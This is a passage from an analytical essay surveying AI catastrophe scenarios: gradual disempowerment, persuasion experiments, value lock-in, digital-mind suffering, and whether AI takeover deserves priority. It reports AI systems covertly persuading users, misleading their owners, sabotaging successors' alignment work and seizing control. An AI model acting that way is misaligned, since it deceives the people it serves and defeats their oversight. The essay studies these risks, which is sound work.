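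The hypothesis depends on whether repair keeps pace with damage. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of 100 units. Every year new disruptions reduce this capacity by 10 units, and repairs restore 8. After 30 years the capacity is down to 40, and a shock of 50 destroys the society. If repairs had restored all 10 units each year, the society would have survived that shock. Kasirzadeh discusses how researchers might set critical thresholds but leaves evaluating them to other work, so we cannot yet use the hypothesis to estimate how near a real society is to one.

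Accumulation and gradual disempowerment are both slow, but accumulation, as Kasirzadeh describes it, brings visible crises and makes society poorer or more fragile. Under the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a society could have low crime, high growth and no crises. Chin puts both under "gradual loss of control", defining the class by accumulated disruptions but illustrating it with an economy in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. A government that watched only for crises might miss gradual disempowerment until people were already going hungry.

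### Damage to shared knowledge

Disinformation matters in these accounts because people who cannot agree on the facts will find it harder to solve other problems. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI changes people's political opinions, which is one way it might cause such damage, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can now persuade better than highly skilled people. In the first study, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics,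 done hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Letting debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When the AI also had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with these debaters.

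These people had agreed to take part in a conversation designed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

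Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. The chatbots had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform, but 40% still never encountered it.

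Lack of opportunity doesn't explain the whole difference. If the covert effect came entirely from the 60% who encountered the topic, it averaged about 0.034/0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark apparently persuades much less than a sustained argument. The 21 points may also overstate the lasting effect, because they were measured right after the conversation. In another test on the same platform, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations within three weeks.

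The two studies are therefore compatible. AI is very persuasive when someone sets out to discuss an issue with it, but a company that secretly adjusted its chatbot would find few such conversations to influence. Velez and colleagues infer that the company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which regulators and customers could more easily notice. However, they tested only one issue, over eight weeks, with a chatbot that avoided arousing suspicion. The results would be less reassuring if people started asking AI directly how to vote.

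This difference affects the formula's total. Suppose two other harms measure 10 units each, every k is 0.1, and harm from persuasion is proportional to the change in opinion. If open persuasion causes 10 units of harm, covert persuasion causes about 1. The total is then 60 with open persuasion or 33 with covert persuasion, compared with 30 without AI persuasion. Overestimating the harm from persuasion tenfold would therefore double the total instead of raising it by 10%.

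Neither study measured k, and an opinion is not the same as shared knowledge. People can change their minds because they have learned something true, or keep their opinions while losing trust in every source of news. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that political contests could come to depend on who has the most capable AI. If so, inequality would make persuasion more harmful, because the richest campaigns could buy the best systems. If rival campaigns had equally good systems, some of the effects might cancel out.

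### Would people notice and resist?

People can see when they lose their jobs, and in a democracy they can vote for someone who promises to act. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same pressures would weaken people's ability to resist. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments, and AI would help states predict and prevent protests. This explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would fail everywhere or come too late.

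Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises this objection against both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, arguing that they model only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people almost as spectators. Disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers' unions have gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

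The criticism is largely right, though it slightly overstates the case. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in that account their resistance leads the government to watch them more closely. The historical cases also partly undercut the criticism, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes, like refusals to join a coup, also become less effective once AI can do the work, so resistance seems most likely to succeed early.

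Jedlička thinks resistance could end badly. People whose income depends on AI companies might form one political bloc, people who have lost their work or independence might form another, and the two might fight. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. Similarly, a bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is bankrupt and all withdraw their money. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline that nobody opposes is less likely, but violent conflict is more likely.

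The same technology could also have different effects in different countries. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country that gave up some of AI's benefits to preserve its citizens' influence would fall behind the others. How much that matters depends on how much growth the country gives up. If it and a rival started with economies of equal size and grew by 2% and 3% a year, its economy would be about three quarters the size of the rival's after 30 years, and it could probably still defend itself. If the rival grew by 12% a year instead, the country's economy would be only 6% of the rival's size. The argument that competition forces every country to follow is therefore convincing only if keeping humans involved greatly slows growth.

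### Ownership and earlier shocks

Even if AI did all the work, people would still own the companies, and the law would let the owners direct them. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a weaker reason to think that the many people who own little would keep their influence. Bales notes that ownership of capital is already very unequal, so a shift of income from pay to profits would widen the gap. If a few thousand owners made every important decision, most people would have lost their influence even though AI had not displaced humanity.

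Owners could lose influence as well. Christiano imagines investors whose AI advisers convince them that their money is changing the world when it is not. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the entrepreneurs were also people, the example shows that owning the most valuable assets of an earlier economy may not be enough to keep power, but not that all human owners could lose it together. That could happen only if owners became unable to understand or correct what their companies did.

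Another objection is that societies have absorbed large technological shocks before. Machines took over weaving and arithmetic, and people found other work, often better paid. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced people only in narrow tasks. Someone still has to decide which sums a calculator does, but AI could make that decision too. Bales is less certain, because AI could raise productivity and so increase demand for the tasks that people still do, or create new jobs, as computers created work in technical support. Unemployment might then rise for some years and fall again.

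The optimistic and pessimistic views disagree about whether employers will continue to need people for some tasks, and wages may not show in advance which view is right. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with both views. Knowing which tasks employers still cannot automate, and whether that list is getting shorter, would be more informative.

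### How permanent the loss would be

Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible", a claim they need in order to call it an existential catastrophe. They argue that recovery would be hard because people would have less money and fewer skills, the law might be too complex for them to follow, and the state could stop a protest before it grew. These are real obstacles, but the paper doesn't estimate how large they would be or show that all of them would arise before people reacted.

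A permanent loss of influence is hardest to explain in the milder version, where people are prosperous and still vote. A majority that disliked its situation could elect a government to change it. Kulveit and colleagues would point out that such a government might rely on AI to write its laws, advise its ministers and carry out its orders, so that winning the election changed little. That is possible, but if the AI systems ignored or distorted lawful orders, people would already have lost control of them in the ordinary sense. If the systems carried out the orders, people could reverse the decline, although retraining workers and rebuilding institutions might take decades. The case that people could gradually lose influence is therefore considerably stronger than the case that they could never regain it, unless something else made the loss permanent.

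Measurements could help to settle this, and Kulveit and colleagues propose several. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of output (separately from the shares of labour and capital), the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of popular content that AI produces and the number and depth of people's relationships with AI. For politics, they suggest the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts and policymaking, and how much democratic procedures still influence results.

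Most of these numbers would measure how much AI does, which is not quite the same as how much influence people have lost. Suppose AI makes 90% of a city's planning decisions. Residents may have as much influence as before if the council can overturn any of these decisions within a week, but they have lost a great deal if overturning one takes three years because nobody at city hall understands the system. Kulveit and colleagues' last political measure, the effect of democratic procedures, comes closest to measuring this loss. A city could collect evidence on it by occasionally reversing an automated decision and recording how long this took, what it cost and whether the staff could do it without the AI's help.

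Such tests would be most useful early on. Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

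## Lasting moral failure while people remain in control

People who keep control of AI could use it to stop their society from changing. In Forethought's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived amid severe moral wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women. Often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Later generations came to see them as wrong, but a government with obedient AI might be able to prevent such a change of mind. This could happen without any deaths and with every AI following its instructions exactly.

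### How an institution could preserve its aims

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the main case that this is possible. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It starts with a state, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution for ever. The dominant power would proceed as follows.

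1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets this AGI run the country, or builds all military and police systems to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. These systems also look out for anyone building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that AGIs which have learned from experience still have the same goal.

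Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because the founders die, their successors reinterpret the rules, and officials sometimes refuse orders. An AGI doesn't age, and machines can enforce rules without human staff who might refuse. MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

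Errors occur in digital storage, but error correction can make them extremely rare. Suppose each binary digit in a copy has a 1% chance per year of flipping, and a machine compares 31 copies every year and restores the majority value. A digit is lost only if at least 16 copies flip in the same place in the same year. For a file of a trillion digits, the chance of losing any is about 2.6 in a trillion per year if the copies fail independently.

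This protects the file, but learning could still change the AGI's goals. If an AGI kept its goals in a separate part that learning never changed, preserving that part would be nearly enough. Today's language models have no such part, because the same weights hold everything they have learned. The institution would therefore have to either stop its AGI from learning, which would leave it badly equipped for a changing world, or find a reliable way to tell whether learning had changed its goals.

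MacAskill thinks the word "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody can leave, misses some central cases in which the rulers could change course but never do. Finnveden and colleagues instead define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree and can happen long before its results appear. A contest between the United States and China for world dominance might settle much about the distant future even if the winner's system of government later changed.

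Such a society might not look oppressive. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects could then sincerely support the regime, and the dictator wouldn't need to watch them. A democracy could entrench its current moral opinions in the same way if each generation made sure the next one agreed with it.

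### What could undo a lock-in

The plan fails at the first step if developers cannot reliably give an AGI the goal they intend, which is a premise of the argument for AI takeover. Copying the AGI does not protect against a mistake in the original, since every copy contains it. A foreign power could overthrow the regime, unless the regime rules the whole world or technology makes defence much easier than attack. A dictator who had not handed enforcement to an AGI could also reconsider.

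A moral failure could become permanent, even though hardly anything in human societies has been so far, because several causes of past upheavals could disappear. Rulers might no longer die, and disruptive inventions would run out once people had discovered nearly everything there is to discover. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. This is a weaker argument, because it shows only that change can stop.

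Rulers also wouldn't need permanent control from the beginning. A government that was secure for ten years could use the time to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the chance of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the chance stays at 10%, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten of these periods, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of never falling. No government in history has come close to the second pattern, so the case for lock-in depends on AI making it possible.

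The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. His objection to the word is fair, but a billion years of a bad regime would still be a catastrophe. Hanson also notes that MacAskill wants civilisation to have enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. This fits awkwardly with MacAskill's argument that a world government would be harder to dislodge because it would have no rivals.

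Preserving a goal seems to be the easier part. It is much less certain that anyone will be in a position to impose one.

### Digital minds as possible victims

A society might lock in how it treats AI systems. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that some AI systems may soon be moral patients, meaning beings that matter morally for their own sake. Their treatment could be catastrophic if AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, there are very many of them, and people treat them according to commercial need. People could then mistreat more beings than ever before without wishing harm to any.

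Long and colleagues divide the claim about experience into one moral claim and two factual ones. The moral claim is that consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient. The factual claims are that certain features of a computation are enough for consciousness, and that AI systems will soon have them. One candidate feature is a global workspace, a mechanism that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. Someone who gave these three claims probabilities of 90%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it, would give all three together a probability of 18%. Long and colleagues give no such figure and claim only a "realistic possibility". They make a parallel argument for robust agency, the ability to plan and pursue goals in a sophisticated way.

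Nobody knows how to check whether an AI system is conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes disagreement about which signs of consciousness to look for and whether a computer could be conscious at all. Biological naturalists regard consciousness as a feature of living things, while computational functionalists think it doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Some philosophers discussed in *Artificial Persons* (2026) hold that an AI system could have interests that count morally even if it felt nothing.

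In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise whether computer systems could be capable of subjective experience, and when. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresented people who already took the idea seriously.

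The number of digital minds is hard to predict, partly because it isn't clear what to count. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but gives a range of several orders of magnitude. If a single model acted as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller would count a hundred minds. The estimate covers systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they feel anything. For some analyses, Shiller rates five traits from 1 to 3, squares the total and divides by 225, the highest possible square. A system with the lowest rating on every trait scores 25/225, or 11%, so nine such systems count as much as one full digital mind. If the ratings ran from 0 to 2 instead, those nine systems would each score zero.

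Long and colleagues cite factory farming, animal research and similar industries, which kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates a year, as a precedent for commercial mistreatment of AI. People were slow to accept that these animals matter, partly because they had come to depend on the industries. But farm animals suffer because the cheapest ways of producing meat happen to make them miserable, and nobody knows whether the cheapest ways of producing AI would do the same. Developers might be able to build systems that enjoy their work. Caviola and Saad's survey respondents reached no consensus on whether digital minds would fare well or badly overall, though they leaned slightly towards well. Whether AI systems would fare badly seems the least certain part of the argument, after whether they would be conscious at all.

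Giving every AI system the benefit of the doubt is also risky. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning that wrongly seeing AI as conscious could hamper efforts to control it, waste resources and expose users to manipulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider giving digital beings the vote. If a country with 100 million human voters gave the vote to a million digital minds, and their number doubled every year, they would be the majority within seven years. This could bring justice to a population that had long lacked rights, but it could also give control of the country to machines that feel nothing.

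### Futures that fall far short

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about futures in which nobody is badly off but most of the possible value is never achieved. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

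MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or environmental damage. They suspect that even this could be worth less than 0.5, which would mean that a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future is better than having this utopia for certain. Many people would find that absurd, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious.

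They reply that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future, and that its inhabitants may not notice. Suppose people filled the galaxy with beings who felt constant bliss but had no knowledge or friendships. This would be close to ideal if well-being consists only of pleasant experience, but nearly everything of value would be missing if well-being also requires knowledge and friendship.

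In a simple model of this reasoning, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is 0.5^5, or about 0.03, and one future in a thousand exceeds 0.48. If we take 0.48 as the best feasible value, only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much. But if we average the five factors instead of multiplying them, about 69% of futures pass the same test. The pessimism comes almost entirely from the multiplication. Multiplying is reasonable if the factors are worthless without one another, but less so if a happy society with little diversity still has most of what matters.

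In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill uses such estimates to set priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar disasters this century, and that the future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. Removing the danger entirely would then add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). MacAskill holds roughly these views, but he isn't confident that improving the future should come first, because it is unclear how to do it.

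A low score on this scale can also mislead. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound barren but could be like our own world without any of the harm and pain. Bostrom's "flawed realisation" covers such futures if the loss is large and permanent, but few people living in one would call it a catastrophe.

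### Suffering on a vast scale

Other futures would be bad for the beings in them. Researchers use the term "s-risk" for the risk of suffering that exceeds all current suffering by several orders of magnitude, so factory farming is too small to qualify. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes agential suffering, which someone causes on purpose, from incidental suffering, which arises as a by-product. A third class, natural suffering, would include the suffering of wild animals on many planets, but Baumann considers it less worrying.

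People could deliberately cause suffering out of sadism, hatred of another group or a desire for revenge. They could also do so in a conflict where one side threatens to create suffering to make the other give way. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths, so a lasting dictatorship would raise the risk of deliberate suffering.

By-product suffering requires only indifference. A company might find that AI systems learn faster from something like pain, or a government might run millions of simulations of conscious people to predict how a population would react. The suffering would stop if a painless method became cheaper, whereas a sadist would have no interest in switching. By-product suffering also fits poorly into the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. It isn't misuse because nobody intends it, but it is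 hardly an accident when the systems work as designed and their owners may know about the suffering.

The examples of AI training and simulated people assume that artificial minds can suffer, which is uncertain because it is unclear whether AI can be conscious. Deliberate cruelty does not depend on that assumption, because its victims could be people or animals. Baumann presents all such scenarios as informed guesses and thinks most of the risk may come from causes nobody has yet imagined.

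### Whether these outcomes belong in a list of catastrophes

Leaving such outcomes out of a taxonomy can change what people decide. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, compared with 95% with it. Anyone who counted only existential catastrophes would choose the government, treating the 5% loss as unimportant without arguing that it was.

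Caviola and Saad found no mention of digital minds in the EU's AI Act or the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. If such minds can suffer, a list of AI risks that covers only harm to people in effect gives their suffering no weight.

Bostrom has defended the narrower focus by arguing that likely futures may divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, since a good enough civilisation might gradually approach the best possible future. Smaller losses would then hardly matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could learn what is morally right and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it. That seems a convincing reason to expect futures in between.

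A regulator could still object that the 5% is itself a moral judgement, and that someone who valued order above diversity might see the world government as an improvement. The regulator could cite MacAskill and Moorhouse, who list what different moral views would already call a catastrophe today, including widespread atheism, 70 million abortions a year, capitalism and restrictions on immigration. A taxonomy that accepted every such verdict would classify the present world as a catastrophe on several incompatible grounds. An inspector can also count deaths, whereas a company ordered to avoid wasting the potential of the future, or hurting software that may or may not feel pain, could not tell whether it had complied.

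These outcomes are hard to measure, which is a good reason not to write such duties into law yet but a weak reason to leave the outcomes out of a taxonomy. A taxonomy can include a possibility before anyone can measure it. The objection about values is strongest against shortfalls, because calling a contented society a catastrophe requires a detailed view of what a better one would be like. It is weaker against vast suffering, which people with almost any moral view would condemn once they accepted that the victims can suffer. It is weakest against lock-in, because people with very different values can agree on whether a constitution still has a working amendment procedure.

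## Whether the other failures are separate from AI takeover

Someone could agree that AI makes accidents, wars, coups and lasting moral failures more likely and still think AI takeover deserves nearly all the attention. People often conflate three claims about these failures: that they have different mechanisms from takeover, that they need different remedies, and that they are comparably important. A broken arm and a heart attack have different causes and treatments, but a doctor who can see only one patient should treat the heart attack. Similarly, a coup may not require a disobedient AI, but it could still matter much less than takeover.

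### The case for concentrating on takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold an extreme version of this view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have aims nobody chose, and would kill everyone on Earth in pursuit of them. It would hardly matter whether a careful company or a dictator built it, because neither could control it. If they are right, a coup that relied on superintelligence would become an AI takeover.

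Christiano is less certain but expects the danger soon. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave a series of lectures in Toronto organised by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, calls both men's messages chilling. Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

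Days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. A constant 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years. His earlier estimate of a coin flip over three years would require about 21% a year. The two estimates are compatible because the earlier one assumes that nobody slows down and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year. Both are one expert's judgement, but if they are roughly right, failures that take decades have less time to happen.

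Takeover also seems harder to recover from than a war or an accident, because AI systems that had taken power would try to keep it. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith likewise singles out the version of the alignment problem he thinks has the highest stakes.

Gradual disempowerment looks like a counterexample, because people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough, argues that this risk mostly reduces to other dangers. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax away more than half. AI might produce most films and books, but people with money would still choose which to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could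 ask truthful assistants where events were heading, and they would have strong reason to change course if warned that they were about to lose power.

In this account, most people could still lose their influence, but a few people would rule. For everyone to lose it, the AI systems would have to mislead their users or serve them badly. The essay allows for exceptions and offers a guess that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay only slightly misaligned for long. Fairly trustworthy systems would help make their successors more trustworthy, while untrustworthy ones might sabotage that work, which could end in takeover.

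Competition also plays a supporting role in arguments about takeover. Dung uses it in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* to explain why someone will build a system able to disempower humanity once that is possible. Christiano worries that China could steal an American company's most powerful models, and that the company would then be under too much competitive pressure to slow down, even if it saw the models going wrong. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now" and not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

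This reasoning works better for racing than for war. A race between companies may do little harm unless it leads to an accident, an attack or a takeover, but a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people even if every AI system stayed under control.

### What obedient AI would leave unsolved

Obedient AI could make some of the other failures more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) starts from the assumption behind the takeover argument, that AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity. If such a system obeyed a small group of people, that group would have the same power. Better control over AI would reduce the risk of AI takeover but raise the risk of a coup. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss this tradeoff only because they think current methods won't give anyone such control.

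The argument from recovery is also somewhat weaker, because lock-in could leave the survivors of a coup no more able to rebuild than the survivors of an AI takeover.

A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* nevertheless denies that gradual disempowerment is an existential threat by itself. The commenter argues that humanity's potential would "technically" be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the Earth, killed nearly everyone who disagreed with him and lived a very rich life served by AI. Another reader found this disgusting. The argument also conflicts with Bostrom's account, in which such a future would count as flawed realisation.

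Truthful warnings may not be enough either, because loyal systems can serve people whose interests conflict. Suppose two governments decide each year whether to keep people in charge of their armies and industries. If both do, each gets a benefit of 8. If both hand control to AI, each gets 4. If only one hands over control, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. A loyal AI adviser could truthfully say that both governments would be better off if both kept people in charge, and still advise its own government to hand over control, because that government gets more by doing so whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 4 instead of 2).

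*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a small number of leaders would face such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Let δ (delta) be the chance each year that another round follows. Suppose each government keeps people in charge until the other stops doing so, and then hands over control for good. Keeping the agreement is worth 8/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ), so the agreement holds if δ is at least one third. But if one year's head start let a government defeat its rival, the rival could never retaliate, and the calculation would no longer apply. The reply is convincing for slow economic competition but much less so for a military race.

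*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that competition would make people hand over control even if no AI system disobeyed, revolted or colluded with others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that owners could let their AI compete without any checks and still own the profits. The dispute then depends on whether owners still have control when they no longer understand what they own.

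The second essay also describes how its own argument could fail. People might prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and might treat anyone with a more truthful assistant as a snob or an enemy. Most people would then have chosen not to hear the warnings available to them.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that takeover deserves this priority. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades, because inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them each take time. Meanwhile, they think more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence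 incoherent.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy matter far more. The essay recommends making society resilient enough to absorb failures whatever their cause. It sets military AI aside, so it does not answer the argument about nuclear war.

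Events in 2026 have weakened some of these premises. Lin (2026) concludes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived. Lin cites the more than seven hundred mathematical papers that OpenAI released on 6 October and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, announced on 20 November. Superhuman intellectual ability is hard to call incoherent when it exists in one field, although Lin adds that many experimental scientists see things very differently.

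Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than professional canvassers at raising donations. This is only partial evidence against the prediction, because giving money to a good cause isn't clearly against the giver's interests.

The premise about slow adoption has held up better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to base the normal-technology thesis on disappointment with a new model. Impressive models do not refute it either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They also tested whether AI agents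 could do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against AI soon improving itself in a runaway process, though new models could soon overturn that result.

Such a process would be the biggest problem for their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Christiano warns of that kind of break. *AI is not normal technology* makes the more general objection that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people could control advanced AI safely without aligning its aims with their own.

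Slow adoption limits how much hospitals and power companies depend on AI, so it is good evidence against very large accidents or a rapid loss of human influence. It is weaker evidence against takeover, which could begin inside one company. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely in a data centre could become too capable for people to compete with or control. If so, takeover would not require the rest of the economy to adopt the system first.

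### A test with obedient AI and well-meaning people

One way to find out which failures have separate mechanisms is to remove possible causes in turn. We can first assume that every AI system does exactly what its operator, the person or organisation directing it, wants. We can then also assume that no person means harm.

| Failure | Every AI system does what its operator wants | No person means harm either |
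|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Disappears | Disappears |
| Shared fault that disables vital services | Unclear | Unclear |
| Accident caused by interacting agents | Remains | Remains |
| Nuclear war that starts from fear or a false alarm | Remains | Remains |
| Mass attack | Remains | Disappears |
| Seizure of power by people | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disputed | Disputed |
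| Several harms that make one another worse | Remains | Remains, but weaker |
| Lock-in of mistaken values | Remains | Remains |
| Suffering of digital minds as a by-product | Remains | Remains |
| Deliberate cruelty on a vast scale | Remains | Disappears |
| Contented future that falls far short | Remains | Remains |

Nine of the twelve failures clearly survive the first supposition, which strongly supports the claim about mechanism. The number means little, since a finer or coarser list would change it. A failure that survives isn't necessarily likely. For example, the suffering of digital minds remains in both columns, but it can happen only if such minds can suffer.

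The answers depend on what "wants" means. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed its instruction, but its owners probably wouldn't have given that instruction if they had foreseen the result. If AI systems did what their operators would want if they knew all the consequences, many accidents wouldn't happen, and the argument for expecting gradual disempowerment would be much weaker. Conflicts between operators would remain, because two users who both want the last appointment at a clinic can't both get it, however well their agents understand them.

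The shared fault is an unclear case because a system can try to obey its operator and fail. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and argue that malfunctions might still occasionally happen if researchers solved alignment. The fault stays in the table if "does exactly what its operator wants" refers only to the system's aims, but not if it also includes never breaking down.

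The second supposition is vague too. A leader who launches missiles in the belief that an attack is coming intends to kill people, but may see this as self-defence. Most coups disappear, but not all, because some plotters believe they are saving their country. If knowingly accepting harm counts as meaning it, much of the by-product suffering disappears too, leaving only the suffering that nobody has recognised.

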